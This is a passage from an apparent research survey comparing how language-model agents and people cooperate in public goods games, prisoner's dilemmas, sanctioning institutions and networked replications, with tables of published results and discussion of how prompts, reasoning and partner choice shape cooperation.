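Li and Shirado took their title from Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), who found that people who decided faster in a public goods game cooperated more often. Rand and colleagues concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. Researchers still dispute this conclusion, and Capraro and Cococcioni (2016) reported that extreme time pressure makes people more selfish.

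Li and Shirado tested how reasoning affects cooperation in language models. In their public goods game, four players each hold 100 points and contribute all or none of them. The program doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the players, so a player who contributes 100 points gets 50 of them back. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-shot trials. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and then answer again reduced cooperation by 58%.

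These tests are the closest parallel to the human experiment because they are meant to change only how much the model deliberates, but both may have changed more than that. In the one example that Li and Shirado describe, GPT-4o generated its own list of reasoning steps, ending with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Asking a model to answer again can also suggest that its first answer was wrong.

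They then compared three ordinary models with models from the same developers that had training in reasoning, again with 100 one-shot trials per game.

| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
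| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |

Every reasoning model gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but this didn't always move it further from human behavior. In the dictator game, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gave away almost exactly the human average of 28%, while the non-reasoning models split the money nearly equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of the six models cooperated at rates far above the 28% to 64% range that Gächter and colleagues found among people, and the other four cooperated at rates below it.

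DeepSeek-V3, which had no training in reasoning, defected in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas, so reasoning can't be the only source of selfish play. The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 also can't separate the effect of deliberation from that of training. o1 took 26 seconds to answer on average and GPT-4o took 2, but the models differ in much more than speed. When Affonso switched a single model's thinking mode on and off, cooperation hardly changed.

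The OpenAI and Google reasoning models also punished less. GPT-4o paid to punish a player who had taken points from someone else in 98% of trials, and o1 did so in 59%. When the models themselves had given points to a partner who gave nothing, the rates were 13% and 4%. As responders in the ultimatum game, the two models set their minimum acceptable offers at 10% and 7% of the sum on average, while people frequently reject offers below about 30%. GPT-4o was more generous than people and much more willing to accept low offers.

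The group experiment tested every mix of GPT-4o and o1 agents in groups of four, with 100 runs of ten rounds for each mix. The prompt described future interaction only as uncertain. Throughout the game, groups of four GPT-4o agents cooperated at a very high rate, and groups of four o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%, because the GPT-4o agents' cooperation fell by more than the o1 agents' cooperation rose.

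Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it collected its share of the pot but contributed less often. But groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. After ten rounds, the all-GPT-4o groups had 3,932 points and the all-o1 groups had 740. These figures are consistent with the whole group's gain over what it would have had if every agent had kept its endowment, a gain that can't exceed 4,000 points.

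GPT-4o's contributions fell in mixed groups when some of the other players were free-riding, which looks like the conditional cooperation seen in people. Teo found that contributions stay flat when every player is the same model, and GPT-4o's also stayed flat in that setting. Flat contributions in self-play are therefore weak evidence that a model can't adapt.

### A choice between groups with and without sanctions

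Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents a way to deal with free-riders. As in the human experiment by Gürerk and colleagues (2006), each of the seven agents began every round by joining one of two institutions. Both ran a public goods game with 20 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.6. In the sanctioning institution, members also got 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewards and punishments. In the human experiment, people at first preferred the institution without sanctions but gradually moved to the other, and about 93% were there by the end.

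The table shows averages over 15 rounds. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini-high come from one run each, and those for the other models come from five runs each.

| Player | Contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% (final rounds) | Not given |
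| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% | 43.5 |
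| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% | 39.8 |

Contributions followed four patterns. The four ordinary models raised their contributions to a high level and kept them there. o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero as its agents left the sanctioning institution. o3-mini at low and medium reasoning settings stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at the high setting alternated between giving and withholding.

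Only o1-mini's contributions resembled the decline often seen in people, but they fell under conditions in which people's contributions rise. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people contributed little when they could not punish free-riders. The o1-mini agents could have punished them, but mostly opted out of the institution that allowed it. Among the ordinary models, only Llama contributed as much as people do, though it differed in how it got there. Its agents joined the sanctioning institution and then gave out far more rewards than punishments.

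Earnings depended on punishment as well as contributions. If nobody punishes, an agent earns on average 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Rewards don't change this average, but each punishment destroys four tokens. Without punishment, the Llama agents would have earned about 51 tokens per round, but they earned 46.8. They punished rarely compared with how often they rewarded, but their punishments destroyed enough tokens that they earned less than the GPT-4o agents, who contributed 5 tokens less and almost never punished. In its single run, o3-mini at the high setting would have earned 47.5 tokens without punishment but earned 37, less than the 40 that agents get if nobody contributes or punishes. Alsobay and colleagues found the same kind of loss in many human groups.

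Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the agents' written reasons into 15 types. Agents on the rising path justified 91.5% of their contributions by the wish to foster cooperation. Agents on the falling path did so for 28.1%, and they cited equilibrium play in 35.9% of cases and free-riding in 28.3%. The reasons match the choices but may not have caused them, because a model can write a justification for a choice it would have made anyway.

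Gächter and colleagues found that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation pays much more than mutual defection. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the multiplier on contributions from 1.6 to 2.5, Llama's average contribution went from 18.7 to 18.8 tokens, and o1-mini's fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Neither model showed the human response, though each variation ran only once, so o1-mini's fall may be chance. Llama's contributions also barely changed when punishment was altered, averaging 94% of the endowment when it was weaker and 92% when it was more expensive.

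### Remedies that work among people

Punishment is the remedy with the most evidence from human studies. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can use it to sustain a norm in the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill and each member is tempted to order the expensive meal. The study assigned each of eight Llama 3 70B agents one of four strategies from a mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson (1992).

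- Easy-going cooperators always order the cheap meal and never punish.
- Cooperator-punishers also order the cheap meal, and they punish defectors.
- Moralists do the same but also punish anyone who fails to punish. A rule of this kind, about how to treat people who don't enforce a norm, is a metanorm.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, and cooperate from then on.

After each meal, an agent may switch to the strategy of a randomly chosen other agent, with a chance set by a formula that compares their payoffs. The chance is 50% if they earned the same and 88% if the other agent earned two points more.

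In two simulations, the prompt let the model choose the size of the penalties, and the reluctant cooperators took over both times. In the other four, the prompt set the penalty at three or six times what the punisher gave up, and the reluctant cooperators died out. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call these results preliminary, and each condition ran only once. The agents also followed their assigned strategies without error, and the formula determined which strategies were copied. The experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out a punishment norm someone gives it. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study, where the agents chose for themselves, most rewarded far more than they punished.

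Tewolde and colleagues compared several other remedies under the same conditions. Their games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which an investor relies on a partner to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other. They tested six model configurations in all combinations, three times each, and told every agent to maximise its own points.

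- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round.
- **Reputation.** Players get new partners every round and see what those partners did recently. A fuller version adds the records of the partners' earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a third party that follows a published rule, such as "cooperate if everyone has delegated, otherwise defect".
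- **Contracts.** Players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The agents propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

In theory, all four can make full cooperation an equilibrium, although reputation needs the fuller version for the strictest form of the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and defecting against a cooperator earns 3. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, continued cooperation is worth an expected 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. A defector gets 3 points now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7. A contract can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. If anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points, defecting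 against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points from cooperating. None of this rules out the equilibrium in which everybody defects, so the players still have to coordinate on cooperation.

The table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. A model can score below 0 when others exploit it, or above 1 when contracts pay it extra.

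| Remedy | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
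| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Without a remedy, all the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most games, and the others exploited it. The contrast between reasoning and ordinary models in the 2025 studies had disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models.

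Repetition helped pairs much more than groups, recovering 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33% in the three-player public goods game, where contracts recovered 88%. This is broadly consistent with human behavior, since people also struggle to keep up contributions in repeated public goods games without sanctions.

Reputation produced less cooperation than repetition. The agents even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet. Tewolde and colleagues contrast the weaker result for reputation with an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001), in which people tended to give more in the indirect setting. However, that experiment tested the slightly different question of whether people who have received help go on to help a third person. The fuller records made agents less cooperative. This is similar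 to a finding by Milinski and colleagues (2001) that people judge others mainly by what they did and pay little attention to whom they did it to.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a far stronger effect in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini, some told to be prosocial and others self-interested, met in pairs. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, scored it from −1 to 1, and decided whether to stay connected to it. Agents could also gossip to others. The table shows cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs. In the second game, agents could join an energy-saving programme, and in the third, they invested with a partner who could break the agreement.

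| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Partner choice is the most likely reason the two studies' results differ. Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, so a bad record hurt a player only if strangers chose to act on it. Ren and colleagues let agents drop partners, and defectors ended up isolated. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis reported in 2011 that human groups benefit from the same freedom. The instructions also differed. One team told every agent to maximise its points, while the other assigned some agents a concern for the group and asked all of them to think about their reputations.

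About 90% of the agents' gossip was positive, and the most talked-about agents had the best reputations, whereas negative gossip is more prominent among people. Such positive gossip can do little to expose defectors, which may be why removing it led to a drop of only two to four percentage points.

People rely on repetition, reputation and punishment to sustain cooperation. Among language models, repetition works in pairs but much less well in groups, and reputation works when agents can choose their partners. Punishment works when a prompt prescribes it, but agents seldom adopt it on their own. Binding agreements were the most effective remedy in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison, which had no human data for them. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users switching to whichever model earned most. Under repetition, mediation or contracts, the population then recovered at least 99% of the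 possible gain, compared with 2% with no remedy.

### Language, horizon and wording

All these results depend on a prompt, and some change greatly when the prompt is changed. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three agents play a ten-round public goods game in English and Vietnamese, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Each agent could contribute 10 units or nothing, with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. The prompt stated the number of rounds, told agents to maximise their personal payoff, and could assign them a cooperative or selfish personality.

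Cooperation rose with the multiplier, as it does among people. It began at roughly 40% to 60% and declined over the game, close to the human pattern in the survey that Fehr and Gächter cite. The assigned personalities may partly explain this similarity. Agents with a selfish personality contributed at most 2% of the time, so the average across both types depends partly on the proportion of each.

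Language made a difference of up to 29 percentage points among agents with a cooperative personality. GPT-4o cooperated much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large played almost identically in both. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models pick up cultural norms from the training text in each language. Their own results make this hard to accept, because the paper's account of their two-player games, which also covered Arabic, Chinese and French, is inconsistent. The main text associates Vietnamese with unconditional defection, but the appendix reports that English produced the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation. Misunderstanding may also explain at least part of the effect, since Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread very small payoffs in Vietnamese and maximise its penalties instead of minimising them.

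The effect of the stated horizon is harder to isolate. GPT-4o's cooperation declined in this game, where the agents knew there would be ten rounds, and stayed near its maximum in Li and Shirado's groups, where they didn't know how many there would be. But only one of the two prompts told the agents to maximise their payoff, so the difference can't be attributed to the horizon alone. Teo varied only the horizon, and his largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end. Tewolde and colleagues varied the probability of another round between 70% and 90% in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation hardly changed under repetition, but under reputation, agents cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the reverse of what theory predicts.

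Wording alone can also change how models play. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a community project in which members "invest", without changing the payoffs. Free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46% in their single run, while Llama's contributions stayed the same.

The largest shift is between two of the studies. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods games but free-rode in about 80% of Tewolde and colleagues'. The incentive was the same in both, since a contributor got back half of what they put in. The groups had four members in one study and three in the other, but the prompts differed more. Tewolde and colleagues told GPT-4o to maximise its own points and had it reason before answering. In Li and Shirado's tests, adding reasoning steps alone reduced its cooperation to 33%.

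The ranking of models can differ between studies. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in 23% of Li and Shirado's public goods games, far less often than GPT-4o, but it gave slightly more than GPT-4o in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' groups.

A cooperation rate therefore reflects both the model and the prompt, so it can't be treated as the model's disposition. Differences between models under the same prompt are more informative, especially if they recur in another design. For example, OpenAI's o1 free-rode in Li and Shirado's games, and its relatives o1-mini and o1-preview did so in a longer game with different instructions. For most of the other models, nobody has run enough versions of the same game to separate a stable tendency from a response to the wording.

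Instructions probably influence people as well. In Andersen and colleagues' ultimatum game, proposers read which offer would earn them the most, and their offers were unusually low. A model told to maximise its points is in a similar position. If it gives less than people who received no such advice, the instruction may account for part of the gap.

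## Human group experiments repeated with language models

Some researchers repeat a human group experiment with a language model in place of each person. They keep the payoffs, the number of players and the network of who meets whom the same, so the game can't explain a difference in results. A model's cooperation rate is hard to interpret when the human figure comes from a game with other payoffs or instructions, which makes this design the strongest test of whether models deviate from people. Researchers who have a record of each person's choices can compare individual choices as well as averages.

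Some differences remain even in a close replication. People play for money and remember the whole session, while a model earns nothing and has only the information in its prompt.

### A prisoner's dilemma on two networks

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment published by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues in 2012. In the original, high-school students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on two networks. One was a regular lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other was an uneven network of 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. In every round, each player made one choice that applied to all their neighbours.

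Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator nothing, and if both defected, neither earned anything. The payoffs come from an earlier lattice experiment, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010). They make the dilemma mild, because a player facing a defector earns nothing either way. But defecting earns more whenever a neighbour cooperates. A player with three cooperating neighbours earns 21 points by cooperating and 30 by defecting.

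In the replication, each agent read instructions modelled on the students', with colours in place of the words "cooperate" and "defect". After each round, a new prompt listed what the agent and its neighbours had chosen and earned. The prompt also told agents to maximise their own earnings and stated, falsely, that their neighbours were human. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this false statement substantially changed how the agents played, but give no figures.

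The researchers first ran nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the lattice. The models came from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families and included two versions of Llama 3.1 with altered alignment training. Their cooperation rates differed widely. The 16x17b version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and the researchers used it for most of the remaining tests.

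Choosing a model because its average is close to the human one makes the match look stronger than it is. If nine numbers were picked at random between 0 and 100%, the closest would on average be about 5 points from the human rate of 36.8%. Llama 4's rate was 29.1%, nearly 8 points too low. Its average on the lattice is therefore weak evidence that it plays like people. Results that were not used to choose the model are more informative.

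Some of those results do favour Llama 4. Cooperation among the agents fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among the students. Like the students, the agents cooperated at similar rates on even and uneven networks, although theory had predicted more cooperation on uneven ones. On the lattice, the correlation between the human and simulated cooperation rates over time was 0.61, but it was only 0.28 for changes from one round to the next, so the simulation followed the general trend much better than the short-term movements.

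### Spread, persistence and response to neighbours

The table shows the average cooperation rate and its standard deviation across players. In the control versions, players got new neighbours every round.

| Network | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |
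| Lattice, control | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Uneven network, control | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 points | 8.9 points |

On the lattice, some students cooperated in most rounds and others hardly ever, while the agents all cooperated at similar rates. If identical agents each cooperated at random 29% of the time over 50 rounds, their cooperation rates would have a spread of about 6.4 percentage points by chance, and Llama 4's spread was 6.9. Changing the agents' assigned backgrounds or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, made little difference. Qwen3 32B also produced a narrower spread than people. On the uneven network, Llama 4's spread was close to that of humans, probably because agents with 2 neighbours received very different prompts from agents with 16.

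The researchers ranked the players in each population from least to most cooperative and averaged the gap between players of the same rank. On the lattice, the average gap between Llama 4 and the students was 10.1 points. For simulated players who all cooperated at random at the human average rate, it was 8.5 points. These random players came closer to people than Llama 4 did in three of the four settings. The comparison somewhat favours the random players because they were given the human average, and the difference in averages accounts for at least 7.7 of Llama 4's 10.1 points.

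Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that chance variation around a common average can largely explain the spread among the students on the lattice. But random players with exactly the human average still ended up 8.5 points away, so the students must have differed in more lasting ways.

People also stuck to their choices more than the agents did. On the lattice, students repeated the previous round's choice 64% of the time and agents 58%. Choosing at random at each group's average cooperation rate would have produced repeats about 53% of the time for the students and 59% for Llama 4, whose average was lower. The students' choices therefore carried over from round to round, while the agents repeated theirs about as often as chance would predict. The gap widened when neighbours changed every round, with students repeating their choices 72% of the time and agents 61%.

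The researchers also measured persistence across the whole population by estimating how much of one round's change in cooperation carries over into the next. The agents' coefficient differed from the human one by 0.22 on the lattice and by 0.07 on the uneven network. These estimates are fragile. Replacing 10% of the agents on the lattice with random players raised the difference to 0.54, while replacing 40% lowered it to 0.10.

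The most demanding comparison is of conditional cooperation, meaning how a player's chance of cooperating varies with the share of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. The researchers calculated this separately for players who had just cooperated and players who had just defected. The distinction matters because people's mood seems to carry over between rounds. In the experiment by Grujić and colleagues, people who had just defected were unlikely to cooperate next, regardless of what their neighbours had done.

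Llama 4's responses were far from the human ones. On the lattice, the typical error in the chance of cooperating was 40 percentage points after a cooperative choice and 24 points after a defection. On the uneven network, the errors were 36 and 18 points. Agents often reacted more strongly to their neighbours than people do, and on the lattice, their response after a defection sloped in the opposite direction to people's. The response curves barely changed over 20 repeated runs, so the mismatch is not due to chance in a single run.

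A population of language models can come close to the human average for cooperation without following the rule people follow, because many rules produce the same average. The cooperation rate is 30% if three in ten players always cooperate and the rest never do, and also 30% if every player cooperates at random in three rounds out of ten. These two populations would react very differently to an attempt to persuade the defectors.

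### Adding agents that flip coins

The original researchers suspected that some students had played without a stable strategy, or even at random. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to imitate this by replacing some agents with players that flipped a coin every round. Their main example replaces 20% of the agents, because this improved the match with the timing of human ups and downs. On the lattice, the correlation for round-to-round changes rose from 0.28 to 0.47. The agents' persistence also rose from 58% to 63%, although a coin-flipper repeats its previous choice only half the time. The remaining Llama 4 agents must therefore have repeated their choices about 67% of the time, which suggests that erratic neighbours made them steadier.

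The mismatch in conditional cooperation shrank but remained large, and the average error in the cooperation rate grew slightly. Larger shares of coin-flippers on the lattice had a stronger effect.

| Measure | No coin-flippers | 20% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in cooperation rate over time (points) | 9.8 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| Gap between players of the same rank (points) | 10.1 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 11.9 |
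| Error in response after cooperating (points) | 39.7 | 25.5 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Error in response after defecting (points) | 23.7 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 18.1 |
| Correlation with human cooperation over time | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The lattice matched people better on four of these five measures when 60% of the players were coin-flippers than when all of them were Llama 4. Some of this improvement is arithmetic, because coin-flippers cooperate half the time, which raises an average that was too low, and having two kinds of player widens the spread. The result doesn't show that 60% of the students flipped coins. But since replacing most of the language models with coin-flippers improves the fit, the original fit is not good evidence that the models reason as the students did.

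### Fixed and changing partners

People cooperate more with partners they will meet again. In the networked experiment, the students' cooperation rate was about 8 points lower on both networks when their neighbours changed every round. Llama 4's rate was 5 points lower on the lattice but 5 points higher on the uneven network, where a researcher using the model to predict the effect of changing partners would have got the direction wrong.

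Gao and Raffo (2026) tested this effect in pairs in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*. Their human data come from *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), in which people played 100 rounds with either the same partner or a new one each time. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 4 and a lone cooperator earned 0. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time with changing partners.

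None of the five small open models that Gao and Raffo tested showed a drop of that size. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round under both conditions. Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Falcon 7B's stayed above 87%. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini MoE cooperated more when told that their partners would change, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%. Phi's rate with changing partners is near the human rate with fixed partners, so a model's average can look plausible even when it appears in the wrong condition.

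Departing from human play often earned the models more points. With changing partners, people earned an average of 157 points over the 100 rounds, while the models earned between 233 and 300. Qwen earned 300, which is what each player gets when both cooperate in every round. But Qwen was playing with copies of itself, and the same strategy would have earned nothing against a player who always defected.

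The experiment is a weaker replication than the networked one. In the condition with changing partners, the prompt told the agent that its opponent would change, but the agent never actually switched partners and played against a copy without memory. Each model also appears to have played each condition once, and most of the models date from 2023 and 2024.

The order of the options may also explain part of the extreme cooperation, because Gao and Raffo's prompt always listed the cooperative option first. A model that always picks the first option would look perfectly cooperative in their game. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models in similar games and swapped the order of two actions in the prompt, keeping the words and payoffs the same. The cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points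 for Qwen3 14B and by 40 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and Raffo did not test the reverse order, so their data can't rule out this effect for Qwen.

An earlier comparison also found that the effect of stable partners was reversed. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat a 2014 experiment by Rand and colleagues. Players sat in a ring and interacted with their nearest two, four or six neighbours. A player who cooperated lost 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained two, four or six times that amount.

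Rand and colleagues found that people sustain cooperation in a fixed ring when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the number of neighbours. With two neighbours each and a ratio of 6, for example, a cooperator between two other cooperators gives up 20 points and receives 120, for a gain of 100. A defector at the edge of the cooperating group receives 60 from its one cooperating neighbour. Any player would still earn more in a single round by defecting, but cooperators inside a cluster earn more than the defectors beside it. Such clusters can't form when players are mixed at random.

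Han and colleagues ran each setting five times, with groups of 8 or 25 agents. In one setting, people cooperated more in the fixed ring than in the mixed group, while GPT-4 cooperated more in the mixed group. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the benefit of cooperating or the number of neighbours. In the fixed ring, its cooperation rose and fell in a two-round cycle that people don't show.

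Han and colleagues conclude that language models don't adjust to the structure of a network. Their results support this for GPT-3.5 but only partly for GPT-4, which cooperated more when the benefit was high and the neighbours were few, roughly as people do. In a separate test, they surrounded a GPT-4 agent with four cooperators and gradually replaced three of them with defectors, and the agent's cooperation fell almost to zero. GPT-4 could evidently respond to the players around it, even though it did not gain from meeting the same ones repeatedly. The prompt named the game as a prisoner's dilemma, so some of the play may reflect text about that game in GPT-4's training data.

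The failure to favour stable partners may be limited to older and smaller models. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated much more when they met the same partner again, but there are no matching human data to show whether they respond as strongly as people. Nobody has yet repeated the experiments by Rand, Gracia-Lázaro or Montero-Porras with current frontier models.

### Human and model groups under disruption

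Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, had groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents play Commons Harvest, a common-pool resource game in which players move around a map and pick apples from six trees. How fast a tree's apples regrow depends on how many are left, and a tree disappears for good when someone takes its last apple. The experimenters told people to collect as many apples as they could.

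Each group also shared the map with a bot that harvested without restraint. The experimenters removed apples one, two or three times per game. Each time, every apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being removed, unless it was the only one on its tree. Every group played all nine combinations of frequency and probability in order of difficulty. Some groups could communicate, people by voice and agents by text.

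The researchers scored resilience, meaning how well a group maintained its shared welfare during and after a shock. They tracked the number of apples, the number of trees, how equally players shared the harvest, and how long players waited between apples. For each indicator, they compared the disrupted game with a baseline and calculated

ρ = (t_d + F·Δt_f + R·Δt_r) / (t_d + Δt_f + Δt_r).

Here t_d is the time before the shock, Δt_f the time from the shock to the worst point, and Δt_r the time from the worst point to the end. F and R are the average ratios of the indicator to its baseline during the decline and the recovery. The paper defines them as integrals, but an undisturbed group scores 1 only if they are averages. Suppose the shock comes at step 100 of 250 and the worst point at step 150. If the indicator averages 60% of its baseline during the decline and 80% during the recovery,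 the score is (100 + 30 + 80)/250 = 0.84.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four indicators, which penalises a single bad result, so a group can't make up for losing its trees by sharing the last apples equally. If three indicators are 0.9 and one is 0.3, the ordinary average is 0.75 but the harmonic mean is 0.6.

Human groups consistently scored higher than GPT-4 groups, and their scores stayed high as the disruptions became worse. Communication made only a modest difference to the human groups. GPT-4 groups without communication scored much worse with each increase in difficulty. Communication improved their scores at every level, but the scores still dropped sharply when removals were both frequent and large.

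Human and GPT-4 groups shared the harvest about equally well and picked apples at a similar pace, but the human groups left more apples and trees. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people avoided taking the last apple from a tree, while the agents tended to take it. The GPT-4 groups typically exhausted the map before 250 steps, so the researchers ran a longer version with only people, using 1,000 steps and slower regrowth. In that version, about 60% of the trees and a quarter of the apples remained on average, and the groups that could talk scored above 0.79 in every scenario.

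Both people and agents used most of their messages to share information about the map, rather than to make agreements. GPT-4 may therefore have benefited mainly from having more information about its surroundings. People asked more questions than agents did, and agents described their own plans more often.

The gap between people and GPT-4 is hard to interpret because people saw the map on a screen, while GPT-4 read a program-generated description of it. An agent that takes the last apple may be greedy, or may not have understood that it was the last. All groups are also scored against the same baseline, so a group that keeps more apples in quiet periods scores higher even if a shock hurts it just as much. The human advantage is real, but part of it reflects better everyday management of the trees rather than better recovery.

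### How cooperation ends

People tend to defect near the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they know which round is last. With experience, they expect this of each other and defect earlier, so cooperation unravels from the last round backwards. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in groups of five agents running on the same model. Every pair played a ten-round match, and the group repeated this many times. Agents saw anonymous records of earlier matches, and the researchers noted the round in which each agent first defected.

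The five open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, didn't show the human pattern cleanly. Some switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, or defected early for no apparent reason. Such erratic play makes the measure hard to interpret, because an agent that defects at random in one round out of ten will first do so in about round 7 on average. That looks like late defection, even though the agent never takes the end of the game into account.

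Jung and colleagues then told two of the five agents to keep cooperating and to forgive occasional defections. Among people, such resilient cooperators can keep cooperation from breaking down. They had a similar effect with the three reasoning models, where the other agents cooperated 9 percentage points more on average and first defected 0.6 rounds later, although one of the three, Olmo 3 7B, hardly changed. With the two ordinary models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the other agents cooperated 10 percentage points less.

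The written reasoning of Qwen3 8B shows why a reasoning model might defect early. Qwen calculated that cooperating earns 3p points and defecting earns 4p + 1, where p is the chance that the other player cooperates, so defecting is always better. That is correct for a single round but ignores how the choice affects later rounds. When the researchers added a reminder that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total, Qwen cooperated more and defected later, while Llama barely changed. Qwen's cooperation broke down partly because it did not consider later rounds, whereas people stop cooperating because they look ahead to the end of the game.

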